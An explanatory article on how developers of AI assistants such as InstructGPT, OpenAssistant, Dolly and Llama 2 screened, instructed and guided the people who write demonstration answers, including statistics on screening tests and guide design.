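# Screening, instruction and style guidelines for people who write demonstrations for AI assistants

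## What demonstration writers do and why their instructions matter

Demonstration writers write example answers for an AI system to learn from. Each demonstration consists of a request and an answer to it. The developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT start with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and teach it to act as an assistant partly by training it on these demonstrations. The writers may be contractors, volunteers or company staff. They usually work from a written guide to what a good answer contains, what to decline, how to sound and how much to write. OpenAI's papers call them "labelers" and Meta's call them "annotators", because they also judge answers that the model produces.

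### What a base model does with a question

Before this training, the developer has a base model, which only continues text. One example is GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's first commercial language service. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in a large dataset of Internet text, not to safely do the task a user wants.

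In an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model tries to "guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". A webpage with one request like this may well contain a worksheet of them, so the list is a sensible prediction even though it doesn't answer the request.

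*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's fuller account of the work, gives more cases like this. It describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments. When asked the purpose of a list in some computer code, it gave four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. The base model can often do the task, then, but a plain request does not reliably get it to do so. Putting carefully chosen examples before the request helps, but only partly. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time,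 and to GPT-3 with such examples 71% of the time.

### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A writer who receives a prompt has to work out what the person wanted and then write the answer the assistant should give. Ouyang and colleagues asked their writers to infer the intent behind each prompt, to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear, and to consider unstated wishes, such as wanting a true answer. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a dataset built by volunteers, describes replying as the assistant as a laborious task that often requires outside research, and also as the one many volunteers enjoyed most.

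Developers then continue the base model's training on these pairs, which is supervised fine-tuning. The method is still next-word prediction, but the text to predict is now the writer's answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), the loss, the number that training drives down, is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

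where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to a token after the prompt and the part of the answer already written. If the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the word the writer chose, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the model gave it 0.01, the word adds about 4.6. The loss is low when the model would have produced the writer's answer word for word, and that is all it rewards. It has no term for whether the answer is true, kind or useful. An equally good answer in other words earns no credit, and a writer's mistake trains the model just as a fact does.

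When Meta's developers trained the open Llama 2 models on demonstrations, they set the loss on the user's tokens to zero, so the models learned only from the answers (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *LLAMA 2*, 2023).

The formula also implies that when writers' habits differ, fine-tuning reproduces the mixture rather than picking the better habit. Suppose 100 writers answer the same prompt and 70 open with a greeting. The probability $q$ of a greeting that minimizes $-70\log q - 30\log(1-q)$ is 0.7, so an assistant that samples from its own probabilities will greet about seven users in ten. If the writers all follow a guide on whether to greet, $q$ moves towards 0 or 1. Real prompts seldom repeat exactly, but the assistant uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit in one kind of answer can turn up in others.

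How closely a model matches the writers' exact words is still an imperfect measure of how good an assistant it is. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes over their demonstrations. After the first pass it was already overfitting, meaning its loss on answers outside the training set had stopped improving, but people's preference for its output kept rising with further passes.

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations takes far less computation than the training that comes before it. Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself, or a little over 0.1 percent as much. OpenAI suggests thinking of the whole tuning process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training can't teach it much that is new. If that is right, demonstration writers mainly choose among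 the many ways the model could already respond.

In the usual pipeline, people next rank several of the model's answers to a prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on those rankings to score answers as the people would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well.

### The default persona and the limits of correctness

A user can ask an assistant to be formal, be funny or talk like a pirate. Most requests do not specify a manner, and the tone, opinions, caution and habits the assistant then shows are its default persona.

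Some measurements support the term. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a base model can play many characters, since it predicts what each would say, and that later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant. The researchers told three openly available models to act as each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and an oracle, and recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to each word. In all three models, the activations varied mainly along a line from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as evaluators and consultants. When the models were not told to play a character, their activations were close to the sober end.

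The three defaults differed, however. The traits nearest to the default included "calm" and "methodical" for Google's Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" for Alibaba's Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Meta's Llama. These labels are rough because they rest on similarities between averaged activations, but they suggest that developers have considerable choice about what character a "helpful assistant" has.

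The same room exists in a single answer. Take the question of how many pounds there are in a kilogram. Two writers might submit these (invented) demonstrations:

- "About 2.2."
- "Good question! One kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. That's a rounded figure, so if a small difference would matter, as with a medicine dose, use 2.2046. Tell me the weight and I'll happily convert it for you."

Both answers are correct. Someone in the middle of a recipe wants the first, and may tire of reading nearly forty words to find one number. Someone working out a dose is better off with the second. The writer usually cannot tell which person is asking. Ouyang and colleagues note that their writers did not see the context in which a prompt or its answer would appear.

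Sometimes the prompt determines the right style. Ouyang and colleagues include a realistic but fictional customer prompt for a chatbot called Marv, who complains about being asked how many pounds are in a kilogram before answering 2.2. Sarcasm is correct there because the customer asked for it. When the prompt doesn't specify a style, either each writer chooses one and the assistant learns the mixture, or a style guide sets one rule for everyone on whether to greet the user, when to include a caveat, how precise to be and whether to offer more help.

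Whoever writes the guide therefore helps shape the persona. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes on the preferences of its writers and also those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also say that more study is needed on exactly how different instructions affect the writers' data and, through it, the model.

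### Four projects and their scale

Four projects from 2022 and 2023 published enough about their writers to be worth close study: InstructGPT (the first), OpenAssistant, Dolly and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2. OpenAssistant was a volunteer effort to give outside researchers the kind of data that large laboratories kept to themselves. Dolly came from Databricks, a data software company that wanted a model businesses could use commercially. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* reports that OpenAI's terms forbade training a competing model on ChatGPT's output, so Databricks asked its employees to write the data instead. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that the company was trying "to show the model how to behave".

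| Project | Writers | Published size | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 40 contractors | 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations | mostly the contractors, some from customers |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, 69,614 of them in the assistant's role | the volunteers |
| Dolly (Databricks, 2023) | thousands of employees | 15,015 records | the employees |
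| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | annotators from outside vendors | 27,540 demonstrations | the annotator who wrote the answer |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure of nearly 13,000 overstates how much separate writing was done. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts. Early in the project, each general instruction they wrote came with several worked examples, which the researchers turned into multiple training items. The median demonstration was 18 tokens, about a sentence, for contractors' prompts and 39 tokens for customers' prompts, but only 1,430 of the training prompts came from customers. OpenAI hired the contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test, and kept the team small so that the researchers could stay in close touch with them.

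OpenAssistant's total counts both sides of each conversation and includes 8,576 synthetic messages. Volunteers could write several replies to the same message, and other volunteers then ranked them. The dataset therefore holds many cases like the two kilogram answers, where one prompt has different acceptable responses, along with a record of which one people preferred. It covers 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. Kilcher and colleagues also warn that a small number of the 13,500 volunteers wrote a large share of it.

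Databricks states in its description of the Dolly dataset that employees wrote both the prompts and the responses, in eight categories, seven from the InstructGPT paper and one free-form. The company told them not to use generative AI for either part. Halfway through, it let them answer one another's questions and asked them to choose only those they could reasonably expect to get right. About 5,000 people were invited, an average of three records each if all of them took part. Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi conceded to Tech Brew that although the group was spread over 40 countries, it came from a technology company and was mostly male, with very few doctors or musicians.

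The most informative evidence on quality comes from how Meta collected its 27,540 demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues started with public instruction data, then replaced millions of third-party examples with far fewer written by their own vendors' annotators, and report that results improved notably. They also found that model performance could differ markedly depending on the vendor and annotation platform. They do not separate the effect of the writers from the effect of the instructions, so this is stronger evidence that the source of demonstrations matters than that the instructions do.

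### How much people still write

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at that point because Touvron and colleagues compared 180 human answers with the fine-tuned model's and found, to their surprise, that the model's were often as good. They concluded that annotators' time might be better spent choosing between outputs, and went on to collect more than 1.4 million such comparisons, roughly 50 for every demonstration. The check was small and the developers made it themselves, but the reasoning is easy to follow, because a model that can already imitate its writers gains little from another written answer and may gain more from a judgment between two of its own.

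By 2026, human-written answers are one of several possible parts of post-training, which is everything that happens to a model after it learns to continue text. Lu and colleagues say post-training may include supervised fine-tuning on "curated conversations", reinforcement learning from reward models that learn from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. They give no proportions, and curated conversations may contain answers written by a person, written by a model, or corrected by a person.

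## Choosing the writers

Developers have good reason to choose demonstration writers carefully, because fine-tuning copies the writers' mistakes and mannerisms too. OpenAI and Meta tested candidates first. OpenAssistant accepted any volunteer, and Databricks any employee who wanted to take part.

### OpenAI's four criteria

Earlier projects that trained language models on human feedback had mostly dealt with summaries, but InstructGPT's contractors would see whatever customers typed, some of it controversial or upsetting. Ouyang and colleagues therefore looked for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful output. They scored each candidate in four ways.

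The researchers assembled a set of prompts and answers, and candidates flagged the sensitive ones. The researchers defined sensitive text as "anything that could elicit strong negative feelings" because it was toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental, political or the like. They also labelled the set themselves and measured each candidate's agreement rate, the share of items on which the candidate's label matched theirs.

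The candidates also ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings in the same way.

In the only writing task, candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced reply. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged each candidate's scores.

Finally, candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas. They write that, for legal reasons, they could not hire contractors based on demographic criteria, so they asked about this ability instead. A person may have it through work, study or family as well as through belonging to a group.

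The researchers then used anonymized data to pick the people who did well on all four. Because the self-assessment has no right answer, they made the final choice by judgment. Their soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They do not report how many people applied.

The self-assessment question is the weakest part of this screening. Candidates who want the job have an incentive to claim a long list of topics, and OpenAI's published procedure includes no check on their claims. The question also conflicts with the flagging task, where a candidate who recognizes and flags an insult the researchers have never heard will agree with them less. A soft cutoff at least lets someone review the disagreements before rejecting that candidate.

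A different problem with the writing task is that it covered a kind of prompt the writers would seldom meet. According to the contractors' annotations, which do not cover every prompt, only 0.9% of the training prompts with demonstrations had sensitive content, compared with 6.9% of the prompts used for rankings. The test therefore suited the ranking work better than the writing. People who answer delicate questions tactfully may also be good at explaining photosynthesis or drafting product descriptions, or they may be long-winded, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

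### Meta's four tests

Touvron and colleagues put annotators for Llama 2 through a longer process, with a fixed pass mark at each step.

| Test | What the candidate did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language skills | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Sensitive topics and ranking | 42 questions, including two written answers that Meta's staff reviewed by hand | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 on the written ones |
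| Judging quality | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking different answers to one prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, which Meta's staff assessed for readiness for production | An average above 4 |

Meta first tested basic language skill, which is not among OpenAI's criteria. This order makes sense if only because it saves staff time, since a grammar section is quick to mark and spares staff from reading essays by people who cannot write a clean sentence. Meta also asked for more writing than OpenAI did. A successful candidate had written at least eight answers besides the section on style, and Meta does not describe the final ones as limited to sensitive subjects.

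Letting candidates choose 6 prompts out of 18 also makes some sense, because Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and so could stay with subjects they knew in the job itself. But the developer doesn't learn this way how a candidate handles an unfamiliar prompt, which matters if writers will later have to answer questions from real users.

Requiring candidates to pass several tests with fixed pass marks excludes some suitable people as well as unsuitable ones. For example, if a suitable candidate had a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results were independent, only about 66% of suitable candidates would pass all four. That loss may be acceptable to a developer that can recruit from a large labour market, but it is probably a problem for one that needs specialists such as nurses who write well in Portuguese.

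Meta based the answer key for its 31-question test on responses from different members of its own team, and OpenAI's key came from its researchers. Both companies were therefore selecting people who judge borderline cases as the developer would, which makes the data consistent. These people do not necessarily write the best answers, and selecting them lets the developer's own views influence the model a second time, after the guide.

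### What an agreement rate can hide

How hard it is to reach 75% agreement depends on how many of the test items are sensitive, and Ouyang and colleagues do not publish that figure.

Suppose a test has 100 items, 20 of which the researchers labelled as sensitive. A candidate who flags nothing, perhaps because they did not read the items, agrees with the researchers on the other 80 and passes with 80%.

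Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the agreement observed, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers leave 80% of items unflagged and the candidate who flags nothing leaves 100%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0.

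Here is that candidate beside two others, also invented, on the same 100 items.

| Candidate | Sensitive items flagged (of 20) | Other items flagged (of 80) | Agreement | Kappa | Result at a 75% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | pass |
| Careful | 14 | 12 | 82% | 0.49 | pass |
| Overcautious | 18 | 24 | 74% | 0.42 | fail |

The overcautious candidate failed despite finding 18 of the 20 sensitive items, while the candidate who found none passed and scored only two points below the careful candidate. Plain agreement ranks these three in the wrong order if the purpose is to hire people who notice sensitive material.

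The developer can easily fix this by reporting kappa, or by making half the test items sensitive so that flagging nothing scores 50%. Counting missed items and false alarms separately is better still, because a writer who misses sensitive items may produce a cruel or dangerous answer, while one who flags too much will write needless warnings and refusals. OpenAI's writing task gave some protection against selecting people who notice nothing, since they would probably answer sensitive prompts badly.

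When candidates compare two answers at a time, guessing gives 50%, so a 75% cutoff is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, which may be unattainable. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. Unless the items on OpenAI's test were unusually clear, its 75% cutoff required candidates to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another. Meta's cutoff of 27 out of 31, or 87%, suggests either clearer items or more lenient scoring. A developer setting a cutoff should first have its own staff take the test separately and see how often they agree.

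The length of the test matters as well. If a candidate would agree with the researchers on a share $p$ of all possible items, the score on a test of $n$ items has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to the luck of which items come up, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 items and a true rate of 75%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. If the cutoff is a strict 75%, a candidate whose true rate is 65% passes about 7% of the time, one at 75% about half the time, and one at 85% about 97% of the time. So 50 items are enough to separate weak candidates from strong ones but nearly useless for ranking the people in between. Increasing the test to 200 items only halves the error. Meta's 31-question test also separates candidates poorly near its pass mark, where a candidate with a true rate of 85% has a roughly even chance of passing.

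A good argument for OpenAI's soft cutoffs is that the difference between 73% and 77% on a short test is mostly luck, and a second look at the candidates' written answers is more informative than the four-point gap.

A test also needs enough written answers to estimate a person's usual level. If one person's answers typically vary by 0.8 of a point around that level (an assumed figure), an average over two answers has a standard error of about 0.57, and an average over six about 0.33. Meta's final test, with six answers, is therefore considerably more informative than the two written answers in its 42-question test. Even with six, a screener cannot reliably distinguish a usual level of 3.9 from one of 4.1.

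### Opening the work to anyone

OpenAssistant did not pay its writers, and Kilcher and colleagues describe no entry test. Volunteers signed up and chose a task or took one at random, and the organizers relied on other volunteers to sort good work from bad.

They did this partly through points. A volunteer earned more for replying as the assistant than for writing a prompt, but received much of the credit later, and only if others judged the reply genuine and ranked it highly. Volunteers could lose points for answers that others marked as spam or voted down. Moderators had a private leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which listed users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had collected, so that a few moderators could find the worst contributors quickly. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a person had written.

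Kilcher and colleagues checked what this removed. In a sample of 74,781 messages in five languages, volunteers and moderators had deleted 3,422, or 4.6%. A program for detecting toxic text scored the deleted messages markedly higher in all six of its categories, though the scores were still low. For sexually explicit content, the average score was 1.39% for deleted messages and 0.18% for the rest. Many deletions had nothing to do with toxicity. Volunteers may have rejected a message because it was wrong or badly written, and deleting a message also removed every reply beneath it, including good ones.

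That last detail is a drawback of checking afterwards. Filtering wastes the rejected work and the time of the people who read and judged it, whereas a screening test wastes the time of the candidates who fail it.

Open recruitment gave OpenAssistant a range of languages that a team of 40 could hardly have covered. OpenAI's data was over 96% English, and its contractors sometimes needed a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. But OpenAssistant's organizers could not choose which languages or which kinds of work volunteers contributed. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known people in the Spanish machine learning community. Volunteers also liked writing opening prompts so much that the organizers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were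 single prompts that nobody had answered. OpenAI's paid contractors worked full-time and did what the researchers needed next.

The volunteers' data did make a usable assistant. Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon, an open base model, on the highest-ranked conversations. The tuned model scored higher than ChatGPT on a rating of chat answers (1192 to 1110) and far lower on programming problems (0.09 to 0.72). The base models differ, so this is a poor test of the writers. But the results fit OpenAI's suggestion that tuning adds little to a model's abilities, and unscreened volunteers were apparently good enough to teach it how to respond.

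Databricks drew on a narrower pool, its own employees. Employees are not anonymous, which probably discourages vandalism. Tech Brew reports that management rewarded them for submitting examples and for improving their colleagues' examples in a "gamified" process. The company got its data quickly and without a vendor.

Databricks (2023) deliberately kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance" with a detailed standard, and ended the explanation with "Caveat emptor". Databricks also warns in its description of the model that the employees' text may contain typos and factual errors. It later removed entries from the dataset in which the response was identical to the instruction, an error that almost any check at the time of writing would have caught.

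Still, it would have made little sense to have these employees take a 42-question exam, as Meta's annotators did, in order to write three records. Screening a person costs the same however much they go on to do, so it is worthwhile when each person does a lot of work. OpenAI's contractors ranked outputs for more than 33,000 training prompts, an average of over 800 each, and also wrote demonstrations. When thousands of people each contribute a little, the money is better spent on reading what they wrote.

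### What the screening achieved

The contractors who wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs for InstructGPT also carried out its main evaluations, so a good result might have meant only that the model had learned to please these 40 people. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group from the same vendors. These held-out workers took no screening test and produced no training data.

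The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened team. They also agreed with one another more often, on 77.3% (±1.3) of comparisons versus 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened team. The gap is too large to explain by chance.

This seems to count against the screening test, since OpenAI could apparently have got more consistent judgments by hiring people from the same vendors without it. But there are other possible explanations. The test measured agreement with the researchers, and people can agree with each other but not with the researchers, for instance if they all favour the longer answer. OpenAI had also looked for a team that could collectively recognize sensitive speech about many different groups, and such a team may well disagree more. The instructions also changed during the project, so members of the screened team may have judged under different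 versions. Ouyang and colleagues do not offer an explanation, and their data are not enough to decide between these.

Agreement about which model is better is also weak evidence here, because the comparison was easy. GPT-3 often failed to answer the request at all. Preferring a model that does answer takes no special sensitivity, and most literate adults would probably make the same choice.

In a further experiment, the researchers split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for the groups they were trained on and 69.6% for the remaining group. They therefore generalized well from some contractors to others, but the experiment compared only people on the training team, so it doesn't measure the effect of selecting that team.

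For anyone hiring demonstration writers, the more serious limit is that the held-out workers judged outputs but did not write any. A person can see that one explanation of a tax rule is clearer than another without being able to write either. Poor writers can also introduce faults that no model had proposed, such as a false date, a condescending opening or an invented source, whereas poor rankers can only favour the wrong one of a few answers that the model has already produced.

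Screening therefore made little visible difference to a coarse judgment between models, but whether it improved the demonstrations is untested. A developer could test this by giving the same guide and prompts to screened and unscreened writers, fine-tuning a copy of the same base model on each set of demonstrations, and having a third group compare the models' answers without knowing which model produced each one. Fine-tuning is cheap, so the main expense would be paying people to write everything twice.

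### Who the writers were

Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 14 were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree, seven of them a master's, and none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Seven other nationalities made up 5% each. Half identified as male, 44.4% as female and 5.6% as nonbinary or other.

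These percentages are less precise than they look. The figures for gender and nationality are consistent with 18 answers, so "22%" is four people and "5%" is one. Fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors took part, and those who did not may have been quite different. The share of the whole team under 35 could be anywhere from 35%, if everyone who did not reply was 35 or older, to 88%, if they were all younger.

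Ouyang and colleagues conclude from their survey that the contractors mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Filipinos and Americans together make up only 39% of the nationalities. The ethnicity results, in which 52.6% appear as Southeast Asian, list no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi respondents may have picked the nearest one. The slip is minor, but people in Dhaka and Manila have different ideas of what is rude or political, and a team chosen for its sensitivity to different groups should have been described more accurately.

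The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to particular demonstrations. A contractor who wrote a tenth of the demonstrations counts the same as one who left after a week. Finding out whose habits a model learned requires knowing how much of the text each contractor wrote, which a survey by headcount cannot show.

Other projects show a similar tilt towards the young. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an earlier dialogue model, includes surveys of the people who talked with the system and labelled its answers for safety. It reports that crowdworkers aged 25 to 34 were over-represented, and attributes this to how Google recruited them. The response rate among the volunteers who collected conversations was 86%, much higher than OpenAI's, though repeat participants appear more than once in the figures. The paper suggests recruiting more broadly or applying a statistical correction.

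OpenAssistant's contributors were even younger and much less balanced by gender. In a survey of 270 of them, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues had announced the survey on the project's chat server, so it mostly reached people who were already active there. Those people also wrote more, so the results probably describe the author of a typical message better than the typical volunteer.

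In these three cases, a screening test did not by itself make the group of writers representative, and open recruitment did worse, at least on gender. The rough balance of men and women among OpenAI's writers may be due as much to who looks for work on Upwork as to the test. A developer that cares about the mix of writers has to advertise in different places, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group and other developers may not be able to either. A later section covers how much the writers' backgrounds affect the finished model's opinions.

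### Testing people who have a chatbot

OpenAI's and Meta's tests depend on candidates doing the work themselves. OpenAssistant's organizers found in early 2023 that they could not rely on this. Their guidelines forbade contributors to paste in text from ChatGPT. The organizers banned people who did, deleted their contributions, and searched the data for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could not catch everything. The search, for example, misses pasted text that doesn't contain such phrases.

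People asked for their own writing are still tempted to use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (June 2026), a survey of researchers about collecting data from people, reports that 9 of its 155 respondents (5.8%) said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Nobody had told them not to, and they were not contractors with a wage at stake, but they had a professional interest in getting genuine human answers. The figure also counts only those who admitted it. A candidate for paid writing work has more to gain from using AI and less reason to admit it.

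Candidates can use a model to answer an unsupervised writing test, which is a serious problem. A candidate who submitted answers from Meta's own fine-tuned model, which often matched its annotators, might well have averaged above 4 on Meta's last test. Today's models are much stronger, and grammar, which Meta tested first, is now the easiest part to leave to them. A high score on a test taken at home is therefore weak evidence of what the candidate can do alone.

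The older tests suggest some fixes, although none of the four projects tried them. Meta's time limits make outside help less convenient but don't prevent it. A supervised session does more to prevent it, particularly if candidates then have to explain why they included or left out a caveat. The developer can also keep the text from that session to compare with later work.

If the job is to correct a model's drafts, candidates would be better tested on fluent answers with planted errors than on writing from scratch. The errors they miss and the correct statements they change would need separate counts, because a single percentage would not distinguish someone who overlooks mistakes from someone who introduces them. A candidate who approved every draft unread could also score very well on a single percentage if most of the sentences were correct.

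## Writing the guide, training the writers and revising the text

Writers who pass a demanding test still have to learn what a particular developer wants from an answer, and they learn it from the guide and from the people who explain and enforce it.

### The guides as documents

OpenAssistant published the fullest guide of the four projects. LAION, a German nonprofit, organized the project, and LAION's *Guidelines* has separate instructions for each volunteer job: replying as the assistant, writing as the user, labelling messages and ranking replies. The instructions for replying as the assistant list 11 things to do and 15 to avoid, most of them a sentence long, on subjects from politeness to the formatting of tables. Volunteers who were unsure about a message could ask on the project's chat server. The page also links to worked examples, to a survey where volunteers could rate each guideline,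 and to the project's code repository, where anyone could propose a change to the wording.

LAION tells the people who label and rank replies to judge them by the same guidelines the writers follow, with factual accuracy and helpfulness first. This makes sense because both stages of training then steer the assistant toward the same kind of reply. If a developer told writers to be brief but its rankers preferred long answers, training with the reward model would undo part of what the assistant had learned from the demonstrations.

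The match is incomplete, though. Rankers should place a reply that admits ignorance below a correct one and above an incorrect one, but the list for people writing as the assistant does not mention admitting ignorance. LAION requires volunteers to read only the instructions for their own task, so a writer could easily never learn that "I don't know" ranks above a wrong guess.

Databricks gave its employees two general rules and a brief of one to four sentences for each kind of task, a little over 300 words altogether. The general rules were to take nothing from the web except, for some tasks, Wikipedia, and to keep generative AI out of both questions and answers. Databricks also showed employees examples of typical prompts. These are the briefs, slightly condensed:

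| Task | Brief |
|---|---|
| Creative writing | Write a question or instruction that needs an open-ended, creative answer. A person with general knowledge should be able to respond without searching. Give very specific instructions; the more constraints, the better. |
| Closed question answering | Write a question or instruction that needs a factually correct answer based on a Wikipedia passage. It can be complex and take human-level reasoning, but no special knowledge. Include the passage. |
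| Open question answering | Write a question that general knowledge, or at most a single search, can answer. It can ask for facts or opinions about the world at large. There is no reference text. |
| Summarization | Summarize a paragraph from Wikipedia. Avoid questions that take more than 3 to 5 minutes to answer. Include the paragraph. |
| Information extraction | Ask for information from a Wikipedia paragraph, which should contain everything the answer needs. Include the paragraph. |
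| Classification | Write a prompt that itself contains the items to classify, such as film reviews or products. Any categories will do, and variety is welcome. |
| Brainstorming | Answer a request for ideas with plenty of examples. |

The dataset's eighth category is free-form, and Databricks lists no brief for it. Employees also had no guidance on which Wikipedia passages to choose.

Halfway through the project, Databricks let employees answer one another's questions, but they had to rephrase each question first and choose only ones they could expect to answer correctly. People who write both the question and the answer tend to ask about what they already know, so answering a colleague's question is closer to an assistant's real work. Rephrasing also adds variety with little effort, although writers can change the question to suit an answer they already have in mind.

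The other two companies published less. OpenAI released excerpts from the instructions it wrote for people judging outputs in InstructGPT's final evaluations. The excerpts define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" in a sentence each and illustrate them with 13 examples of good behaviour. They also give guidance on trade-offs, and suggest that judges decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help them.

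Meta published only a one-paragraph summary of its instructions to Llama 2's writers, in an appendix. Meta asked for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, told writers to put harmlessness first where a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, and gave them categories of bad answers with examples. Readers can study the instructions given to OpenAssistant's and Dolly's writers, but have to infer much of what OpenAI and Meta told theirs.

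### What a short brief leaves open

Databricks' briefs are mostly about the question. They include almost no guidance on what a good answer looks like, how long it should be or what writers should do when unsure, and the effects are visible in the records.

When asked which Dutch artist painted "Girl with a Pearl Earring", one employee wrote only "Vermeer". Another, asked what currency the Netherlands uses, wrote a full sentence that repeated the question. One employee called *Dexter* the best television series in the world, while another said the choice between PlayStation and Xbox depends on the buyer's preferences. One recorded answer says William I became king of Holland in 1806, but it was Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's brother.

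In these records, writers made choices that a guide could have settled, and fine-tuning would teach the model the resulting mix of habits. A few records out of 15,015 cannot show how common each habit is.

A much longer guide would probably not have helped. SiliconANGLE (2023) describes the collection as a contest among the company's 5,000 employees, and someone who writes three records for a contest is unlikely to study 26 rules first. But two more lines, such as "Answer in a full sentence" and "If you aren't sure, check or pick another question", would have added very little reading.

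As guides get longer, their rules start to conflict. LAION tells writers to keep replies concise and, in the same sentence, to include further details that expand on the request. Two careful volunteers could both follow that instruction, one writing 30 words and the other 300.

OpenAssistant's interface made this harder. The developers had put a progress bar below the reply box to encourage longer messages. A volunteer might read the guide once but would see the bar with every reply. Anyone writing a guide should check that the interface and the pay reward the behaviour the guide recommends.

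### Rules and examples

A rule covers cases that nobody thought of in advance, but people interpret its words differently. An example settles what the words mean in at least one case.

OpenAI's instructions for judging outputs put examples directly under the rules. One rule is that an output should not assume context beyond what the user gave. If the task is to reply politely to an email, the output should not add that the user can't make it but is free next weekend. If the task is to write an email to Socrates, the output can safely make up a context. These examples show the rule's limits much better than the rule alone, and take only a few seconds to read there. LAION's examples were on a separate page, which some volunteers presumably never opened.

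Writers may copy the style of a sample answer as well as the point it illustrates. If the sample answer in a guide opens with "Certainly!", many demonstrations will too, and the model will learn to start its answers that way. Several short examples in different styles reduce this risk, and so does an example of a bad answer with a note on what is wrong with it. Databricks largely avoided the problem because its examples were of prompts, but those examples could not show writers what a good answer was.

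### Prompts that nobody can understand

Real users write vague requests. OpenAI invented realistic prompts to illustrate what customers sent, and the full text of one is "start with where". The guides differ on what a writer should do with a prompt like this.

OpenAI told InstructGPT's writers to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear, and gave them a Skip button next to Submit. Skipping keeps bad guesses out of the data, where a confident answer to a misread prompt would teach the model to misread prompts.

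However, skipping a confusing prompt also leaves the model without an example of how to handle one. The contractors marked intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, so such prompts were fairly common. OpenAI's later instructions counted asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction was too confusing. But rankers could reward that behaviour only if the model already produced it sometimes, and the demonstrations did little to teach it.

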